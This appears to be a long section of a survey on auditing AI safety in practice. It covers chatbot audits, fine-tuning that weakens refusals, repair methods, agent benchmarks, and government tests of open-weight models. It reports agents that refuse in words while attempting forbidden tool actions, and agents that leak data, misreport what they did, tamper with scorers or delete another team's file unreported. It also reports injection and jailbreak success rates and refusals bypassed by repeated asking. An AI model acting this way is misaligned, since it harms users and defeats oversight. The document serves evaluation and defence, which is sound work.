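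A reconstructed copy of a company's chatbot also leaves out things such as customers' account details, the software behind the chatbot and any hidden policies, according to *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests such copies against organisations' policies. For example, an airline's real chatbot might apply the refund rules to the wrong booking even though the copy states them correctly. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends at least a small manual test of the real chatbot to check that the copy behaves similarly. This is a sensible minimum, and if the results differ, only those from the real chatbot should count towards typical practice.

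Asking a chatbot a question once isn't enough, because its answer can differ each time. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) recommends many automated repetitions, spread over time, with the same location and browser settings. If a chatbot gives 60 acceptable answers in a row to one question, its true failure rate on that question could still be about 5%.

Repeating questions makes an audit slow. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* capped queries at 150 every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, asking ten questions 60 times each would take 12 hours per chatbot. A researcher studying typical practice should generally test more chatbots with fewer repetitions, and save the long tests for products that already look bad. The paper also warns that a platform's terms may forbid automated testing, even for research.

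Researchers often use another language model to grade the answers. *Beyond Single-Policy* reports that error rates vary with the grading model, and that even strong human annotators struggle to judge answers that involve several policies at once. The same grader should therefore score both the best and the typical chatbots, though it may still favour one style of answer.

### Safe words and safe actions

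Refusing a harmful request in text is usually enough for a chatbot, but an agent can write a refusal and still use its tools to take a forbidden action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave six models from leading American and Chinese developers simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine and finance, and made requests that the models should have refused. They scored whether the model refused in its final message separately from whether it had tried to take a forbidden action.

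All six models sometimes refused in words but tried to take the action anyway. One wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while requesting the protected records. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal, the models did this in 219 runs. A test based only on the final messages would have counted all those runs as safe.

The number of mismatches is a poor safety score, though, because a model that never refuses has none, just like a model that always refuses and takes no action. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore use forbidden attempts as the main measure. Their simulated tools also returned everything the model requested, whereas a careful deployer could give an agent fewer permissions. The study measures what a model will try to do, and the resulting harm would depend partly on who set it up.

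The deployer's instructions also strongly affected what the models tried to do. Across three versions of the instructions (neutral, cautious and eager to use tools), the share of runs without a forbidden attempt varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. Two companies could therefore build agents of very different safety from the same model because one wrote better instructions. Software that blocked forbidden actions reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models tried those actions just as often. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so these rates may have changed. An auditor still has to check actions separately to find out.

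Agents can also mishandle data when nobody asks for anything harmful. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report that no agent was fully correct and fully safe across all 12. Agents often completed a task but looked up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. Some also misreported what they had done.

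The institutes scored each task on five to 15 specific yes/no criteria, with correctness separate from safety. One criterion was whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software). The grader could check the email itself instead of the agent's description of it. An outside auditor often can't see an agent's actions in this much detail. To audit a live shopping agent, the auditor could open a test account with invented personal details and check which orders, messages and changes appear.

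An agent can get a misleadingly high safety score if it never reaches the risky steps of a task. Suppose two agents face the same ten safety criteria. One finishes its tasks and passes eight, for a score of 80%. The other gets stuck early, so six criteria never apply, and it passes the remaining four, for a score of 100%. Baek and colleagues leave untested criteria out of the score but also track how many there were. Without that count, an audit could rank the less capable agent as safer.

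## Testing what fine-tuning does to safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations to turn it into a clinical assistant. The model's score on medical exam questions barely changed, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 57.5%. The model also began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

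Qi and colleagues first showed the problem in 2023, when they fine-tuned a frontier model on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful examples and found that it complied with more harmful requests than before. A safety test of an original model is therefore weak evidence about its modified versions, as Toh and Jain also argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

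Safety training mainly affects how a model begins its answer. Most fine-tuning data consists of requests followed by helpful answers, so fine-tuning probably pushes the model to begin helpfully whatever the request.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, Llama-3.1-8B planned a bank robbery when asked to help with one. A version given the same amount of training on school maths problems still refused.

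Qi and colleagues had suggested that safeguards weaken either because the model forgets which requests are harmful or because its training to be helpful competes with its training to be harmless. To test for forgetting, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model. They then applied it to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked about as well as before in all of them, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. This is good evidence against forgetting. Just before the first word of the answer, however, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones, especially in the models that had become most compliant. This change may cause the weaker refusals or only occur alongside them.

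The kind of training data makes a big difference:

| Training data | Rise in harmful compliance (Cao and colleagues) | Fall in refusal rate (Seth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Dolly) | Median of 22 points | 26 to 44 points |
| Code | Median of 15 points | 0.3 to 65 points |
| Maths | A few points at most, except in one model | 0 to 6 points |
| Medicine | A few points at most | 16 and 24 points |
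| Law | Not tested | 28 and 36 points |

The two columns come from different models and prompts, so only the broad pattern is comparable. Fine-tuning on maths usually does little damage to safeguards, but it raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of refusals after training on the same maths problems.

The training method also affects how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Most of Cao and colleagues' versions used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. When fine-tuned on general instructions and code, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA, and with 54% to 84% after training that changed all its weights. Even repeating the same training with a different random starting point changed harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage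 points. A developer therefore can't rely on a test of someone else's fine-tuned model, even one trained on the same data.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards in models behind an API. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced a death threat after fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset, though the original model had not.

Some people also remove refusals on purpose, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 entries on Hugging Face linked to such removal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classes deliberate removal as a misuse risk and unintended loss as an accident risk. Cheap tests and repairs can help close the practice gap when the loss is accidental, because developers then have good reason to use them, but people who weaken a model deliberately will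 not.

### Running a paired test

A paired test compares the modified model with the original on the same prompts. It shows how much of an inherited safeguard, in this case the trained refusals, has survived the modification. Whoever is legally responsible for a modified model, the developer who fine-tuned it is usually best placed to run the test:

1. Find the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. Run both models with the same settings and the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model).
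2. Give both models the same harmful requests and the same harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests should sound alarming, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and some should come from the work the model is meant to do.
3. Score each answer as compliance, refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture without the requested help) or nonsense.
4. Subtract the original model's rate from the modified model's, separately for harmful and harmless requests.
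5. Ask people to judge a random sample of answers from both models, without seeing the scores, and compare their judgements with the scorer's.

Suppose the original model complies with 15 of 300 harmful requests (5%) and the modified model complies with 75 (25%), a rise of 20 percentage points. Because both models get the same requests, the tester can also see which answers changed. If 65 went from refusal to compliance and five went the other way, the margin of error is about five points, so the true rise is probably between 15 and 25 points.

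Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. A model that fine-tuning has broken might too, because nonsensical answers aren't harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) shows how to check for such damage with a reasoning test. In one audio model, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 53 points while reasoning accuracy fell by only five, so the model had stopped refusing many harmful requests even though its abilities were mostly intact.

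Safety tests should count blank answers separately from safe and unsafe ones, because a model that runs out of space before finishing an answer hasn't refused the request. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight model that its developer trained for reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, it gave no final answer more than a third of the time. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the blanks as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%.

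The choice of harmful requests can also reverse the result. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 80% of the requests in one benchmark and 22% in another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the same harmless fine-tuning could appear to lower or raise safety, depending on the benchmark and the scorer. A tester should therefore use several sets of requests and report each result as well as the average.

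The scorer is usually another language model, and its mistakes affect the difference in a predictable way if it makes them equally often on both models:

Measured rise = true rise × (1 − share of harmful answers it misses − share of safe answers it wrongly flags)

If the scorer's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, a true rise of 20 points is measured as 16. But fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so the scorer's error rates may differ between the original and fine-tuned models. The measured rise could then be too large or too small, so people need to check answers from both models.

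Researchers often don't have people check the AI judges' decisions. Cao and colleagues used two AI judges and no human check. The judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA versions, but two AI judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Latif and colleagues had no human check either.

### Fine-tunes that people have shared

Most of the evidence above comes from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had published. They took the four open-weight models of one to two billion parameters that had the most fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face in January 2026, and collected 2,688 modified versions. A keyword search of the models' descriptions reduced these to 1,298. An AI model then checked whether each description covered the task, the training method, the data and safety, and found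 safety information in only 147. Han and Takahashi chose a varied set by hand from the better-documented models.

The main study covers 14 models from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Two are the original models, one is Llama before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and the other 11 are fine-tunes. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and averages results on five public sets of harmful requests.

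| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Models | Change in safety score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2 | −13.5, −3.1 |
| Using software tools | 3 | −5.7, −1.1, +18.5 |
| Safety or content moderation | 2 | −14.2, +0.5 |
| Assessing cyber threats | 1 | −2.0 |
| Following instructions with step-by-step reasoning | 1 | +6.2 |
| Following instructions, using harmful data | 1 | −2.7 |
| Removing refusals | 1 | −1.9 |

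Eight of the 11 became less safe, and the median change was a two-point fall. There are too few models of each type to say which type is most dangerous, especially as the results for two types point in opposite directions. Han and Takahashi report an average fall of 4.9 points for the Llama family, but they count the raw Llama as a fine-tune. Without it, the average fall is 3.1 points. The Qwen family's average score rose by 0.7 points.

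The worst result was a fall of 14.2 points, in a Llama model trained on content-safety data, but that training may not have damaged any refusals. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the model's weights differ by 18.3% from those of the Llama it was compared with, exactly as much as the raw Llama's do. This suggests that its maker started from the raw model, which had no refusal training to lose. The same is true of the Llama coding model. For these two, the study probably compares two different kinds of training rather than a model before and after fine-tuning.

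The best result came from a Qwen model that gained 18.5 points on safety, but it also lost nearly 30 points on accepting harmless requests, so much of its apparent improvement may just be a tendency to refuse. All four Qwen fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than the original did.

Another odd result is that the model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt that told it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage. People who download these models may not use such a prompt. The scoring was also noisy. Three AI judges scored the answers by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22% of them, and no human checked the results. Some answers that the judges counted as harmful began with "I'm sorry but I cannot assist". Han and Takahashi therefore treat the size of the changes as a rough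 guide.

Han and Takahashi also warn that their sample isn't random, so its averages don't estimate how much safety public fine-tunes lose in general. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because people who document their models well may also be more careful, but Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models. In their tests of four fine-tunes each of two larger models, the average safety score rose by 1.4 points for the model with 8 billion parameters and fell by 2.3 for the one with 27 billion.

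Other tests of published models also gave mixed results. Latif and colleagues found unsafe output in 15.4% of VibeThinker-3B's responses, compared with 10.5% for the model it was built from. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with their originals. The effect on safety varied by model family, so a hospital can't assume that a medical fine-tune is safer or less safe than its original. UltraMedical models were consistently safer, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size.

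Taken together, these studies support the claim that fine-tuning often weakens refusals. They don't support any single figure for the typical loss.

### Counting models or downloads

Even with a random sample, the typical loss would depend on whether each model counts once or in proportion to its use. Suppose three modified models have these results:

| Model | Rise in harmful compliance | Downloads |
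|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 900,000 |
| B | 10 points | 90,000 |
| C | 40 points | 10,000 |

The plain average is (2 + 10 + 40) ÷ 3 = 17.3 points. This is the expected rise for a model picked at random from the three, and it suits a study of how well developers maintain safeguards. Weighting by downloads gives (2 × 900,000 + 10 × 90,000 + 40 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.1 points, the expected rise for a randomly chosen download. The unweighted median is 10 points, and the download-weighted median is 2 points.

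The weighted average can also help someone decide which model to repair first. Halving model A's small rise would lower the average by 0.9 points, while repairing model C completely would lower it by only 0.4. The decision also depends on the stakes of each model's use.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers. A programmer's automated tests may download the same model every night without anyone reading its answers, and some people try a model briefly and never use it again. Tse and colleagues note that decentralised release makes the real use of open-weight models hard to track, and scans for self-hosted models exposed online find only some of them.

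About two-thirds of the 12,360 entries in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* were re-uploaded compressed copies. Counting each entry as a separate model exaggerates the variety of models, while counting only the original's downloads misses the people using the copies. It is better to group the copies with their original and add up their downloads.

A few models can also dominate a weighted average. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found an average of 15,461 downloads among 11,598 uncensored models, but the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million. The top ten therefore had at least 14% of all downloads, and a sample that missed them could give a very different result.

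### What repairs cost and how well they work

The cheapest repair is a patch to the finished model. The developer takes the original model and a version of it with extra safety training, calculates the difference between their weights, and adds a fraction of that difference to the fine-tuned model:

Repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − original weights)

Patching Seth and colleagues' clinical assistant with α = 0.2 took 2.9 seconds and raised its refusal rate from 57.5% to 72%, restoring about half of what it had lost. A method that patches layers selectively reached the same refusal rate in 4.3 seconds and kept slightly more of the model's medical knowledge. In a separate run, a full-strength patch left the model with a refusal rate of only 13.5% and cut its medical score from about 51% to 20.7%. These times exclude the work of getting a safety-trained version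 of the right model, choosing α and testing the result.

A developer who still has the training data can repeat the fine-tuning with a method that protects refusals. This takes hours but can work better than a patch. For a Llama model trained on legal text, a patch raised the refusal rate from 52% to 73%, while retraining with protection gave a rate of 94%. Because the original model's rate was only 80%, the developer would need to check that the retrained model hadn't also started refusing harmless requests.

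Han and Takahashi compared three repairs on their Llama models. Their own method calculates a small patch from the original model and applies it to any fine-tune of that model. Calculating the patch takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor. The second repair, RESTA, is a patch of the kind described above, and the third, SafetyLock, adjusts the model's internal activity each time the model runs.

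| Llama-3.2-1B | Safety score | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 27.4% |
| Fine-tunes, unrepaired | 50.9 | 30.0% |
| With Han and Takahashi's patch | 59.3 | 27.9% |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6% |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2% |

RESTA and SafetyLock look equally good on safety alone, but SafetyLock nearly halves the share of harmless requests that the models accept. Han and Takahashi's patch has the highest safety score, but three of the eight models had a worse overall average with it when usefulness was included. Relying on one of the three AI judges could also erase or reverse the safety gain, so the ranking is tentative. Results for another repair, SafeLoRA, varied widely between models and datasets in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

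Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B by training it further on only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the model it was built from, and its maths score barely changed. But the process generated 90,000 answers for a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade. The grading alone would cost $900 at an assumed price of one cent per answer. Claude also scored the final test, and the study didn't properly measure whether the repaired model refused harmless requests more often.

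A patch is a sensible first step for a small developer because it costs so little to try, though licences can add to the cost. SafeTune, the software library that Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs released, is free for research and auditing, but commercial users need a separate licence from the company.

Testing whether the repair works for the model's actual job is the larger expense. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited protected characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. A patch combined with adjustments to the model's internal activity raised general refusals to 97.5%, above the original rate. But the model still refused only 8.3% of the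 unfair lending requests, and 83% of its answers cited protected characteristics. The original model had also done badly on these requests, so even fully restoring its behavior would have left the lender with a model unsafe for loan decisions.

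## Comparing the models people run, including open-weight models

Every deployer chooses a model, though most never modify it. The choice matters most when the model runs without filters or monitoring, as on the lawyer's office computer. Most of the protection then comes from the model's own behaviour, so two equally careless users can face very different risks because they downloaded different models.

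### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish results from 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. No attacker was involved, and a filter for harmful text would have found nothing to block.

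The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
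| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Closed | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

The median of the 20 models is between about 8% and 20%, roughly 7 to 19 points behind the best model. Small differences near the top could be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance.

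The scenarios presumably give the agent a tempting shortcut, which many real tasks don't, so a score of 62.8% doesn't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on most of the work people give it. But graders can also miss cheating. For this reason, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates that an AI monitor found in its own tests as lower bounds.

One model's results can't stand for a whole company's. On Gray Swan's tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0% of the time. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, which suit a business with a lot of routine work. If a business gave 90% of its tasks to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 10% to Gemini 4 Neon, and the tasks resembled Gray Swan's, its agents would cheat about 57% of the time (0.9 × 62.8 + 0.1 × 8.0). An owner who had read about the newer model might still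 believe the figure was 8%. Customers who put off upgrading can have the same problem, since Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Company scorecards don't reflect these differences when their evidence comes mostly from flagship models.

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret to stop developers from training on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

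### Attacks on agents

Whether a model's weights are open is a poor guide to how much it will cheat. Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the models that cheated most, but two closed models cheated more than any of them. The best open-weight model cheated slightly less than Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

The difference is clearer for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives that chance as 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 2.3% for the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

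These figures cover 15 attacks, and the chance for a single attack is much lower. If each attack had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

Solving for p gives about 17% for Nemotron, 7% for Kimi and 0.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. Real attacks aren't independent, but the calculation shows how the risk from a modest weakness accumulates when an agent reads messages from strangers all day.

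Google's newest models were among the best at resisting injection but only average on cheating. A deployer should therefore start with the benchmark closest to the agent's job. Resistance to injection matters most for an agent that answers customers' emails, while a low rate of cheating matters more for one that works unsupervised on a company's own files.

### Combining refusals with usefulness

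Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the index from four public tests and one of its own, which uses common tricks to get around refusals. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons, and leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response.

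The score is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Very different models can get the same score. Suppose refusals had two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary weighted average:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | (2 × 95 + 60) ÷ 3 = 83 |
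| Model B | 80% | 90% | (2 × 80 + 90) ÷ 3 = 83 |

A school might prefer model A for its pupils, but it would frustrate hospital pharmacists, who regularly ask about dangerous doses. Both groups should look at the two rates as well as the score.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without any. A determined wrongdoer would face the same conditions, so this is a sensible way to measure how easy the models are to misuse. It is less suited to comparing how well developers trained them, because a filter that isn't part of the model can raise a closed model's score.

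The open-weight score describes a model run with its original weights and no filter. A business that adds a good filter should stop more harmful requests, though the filter may also block some harmless ones. A downloaded version with its refusals removed will stop fewer harmful requests.

### Government tests of open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its most detailed look at safeguards is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026.

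CAISI ran two tests of whether GLM-5.2 would help with hacking and got opposite results. It first made 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). CAISI then had the model work as an agent on ten tasks that required building a working attack on a flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser. These tasks had no openly malicious framing, and the model refused none of them. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was well protected against misuse by hackers.

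SaferAI, the organisation that scored developers' frameworks, got a result similar to CAISI's second one. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Such consistent refusal gives strong protection but would also frustrate a security team testing its own defences.

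GLM-5.2 did better in some of CAISI's other tests. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it was acting as an agent. Attacks that CAISI tailored to it took more attempts to succeed than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American models. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American models.

These results describe GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact. CAISI calls them a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs it can remove the refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, also had its refusals intact when AISI tested it, but when it refused a hacking task, the testers got past the refusal simply by asking again a few times.

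*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The model was also tested on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

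CAISI isn't an entirely neutral judge of Chinese models. When NIST, its parent agency, announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". But AISI, which works for another government and used partly different tests, reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking abilities, so politics is less likely to explain CAISI's findings.

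### What exposed computers reveal

The government tests cover the most capable open-weight models, which are too large for most people to run at home. *Silent Brothers*, by the security research group SentinelLABS, describes what many people run instead. SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 such computers that anyone on the internet could reach.

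The most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. The ranking of the three families was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, sightings or days online. This consistency matters because about 36% of hosts appeared only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

About 48% of the hosts advertised that they could call tools, meaning the model can ask other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, public access and weak authentication the most serious risk it found. For example, a stranger could ask an exposed model to list the passwords in a company's code. But advertising the ability doesn't show that the owner has connected the model to anything valuable, so the share of hosts that could do real damage is probably below 48%.

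SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training. That is 0.11% of the total, but the share of hosts without working safeguards could be higher, because the scan could detect only standardised prompts that a host revealed in its replies. It would miss owners who wrote their own prompt, sent one with each request, or didn't need one because they had downloaded a model without refusals.

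The denominator is also a problem because it includes hosts whose prompts the researchers couldn't see. If only a tenth of the hosts revealed their prompts, the 201 would be 1.1% of those the researchers could check. Researchers could get a better estimate by dividing by the number of hosts with visible prompts, then testing the refusals of a sample of models directly. They would have to use models whose owners agreed to take part, since sending requests to strangers' computers raises legal and ethical problems.

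Exposed hosts also don't represent everyone who runs a model. Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer by default, so the scan wouldn't find the lawyer's machine unless someone had changed that setting. It also misses hospitals and banks that run models behind a firewall, and anyone who uses different software. Owners who leave a model open to the internet are probably more careless than average, which would make self-hosting look worse than it is. But criminals have good reason to hide their machines, so the scan probably misses some of the worst uses. A survey of businesses that run their own models would measure typical practice better, while the scan is better for finding machines that need fixing.

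### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Testers estimate how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag in hacking ability was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had fallen to four to seven months by July 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag, eight months, in overall ability.

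In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap in hacking had "broadly held".

| Open-weight model | Tester | What it measured | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, in Digital Watch | Overall ability | None named | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
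| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

Other measures make the lag look much shorter. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, beat leading American models in a test of building web pages and apps, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). But a week after Kimi K3's release, AISI and CAISI found it well behind the best American models at hacking. A developer can catch up on common tasks before dangerous ones,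 so a policymaker worried about cyber attacks should use the hacking figures.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, then sometime between March and June 2027 open-weight models will match the hacking abilities of a closed model released in November 2026. After that, people could use those abilities without the original developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer couldn't ban anyone who misused them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time because defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses first, but a hospital that takes a year to replace old software wouldn't finish in time.

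The lag could still change. In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, which came out after that jump, on three new simulated attacks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. Users can't prompt a model to use knowledge it lacks, though further training might restore that knowledge. The model might have been even better at hacking without the cut, but it still equalled the best closed models of June.

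An open-weight model that matches a closed model can still be too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, at least 200 times as many as the models in the most common size range on the exposed hosts. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Companies and well-funded criminals can rent machines with that much memory, and using a big open-weight model can be cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A few capable groups may therefore use open weights in the most dangerous ways long before such use becomes typical.

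### The safety case for openness

Open weights also help people make AI safer. Researchers need them to study a model's internal activity, as Cao and colleagues did with their fine-tuned models. AISI uses them for some of its research on making models more transparent. Outsiders could not have run most of the experiments on fine-tuning and repairs without open weights.

Open-weight models also make it easier to check a developer's claims. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission and Z.ai couldn't alter the model during the test. The joint test of Kimi K3 began before Moonshot had released the weights, and the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how the model was hosted. Other researchers can also repeat a test on the same open-weight model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw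 it at any time.

Deployers also benefit from that stability. A clinic that has spent months checking a model against its own cases can keep using that version and keep patients' records on its own machines. A small firm that self-hosts can also add open-weight safeguards. The Next Web mentions Shieldstral, a small Mistral model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

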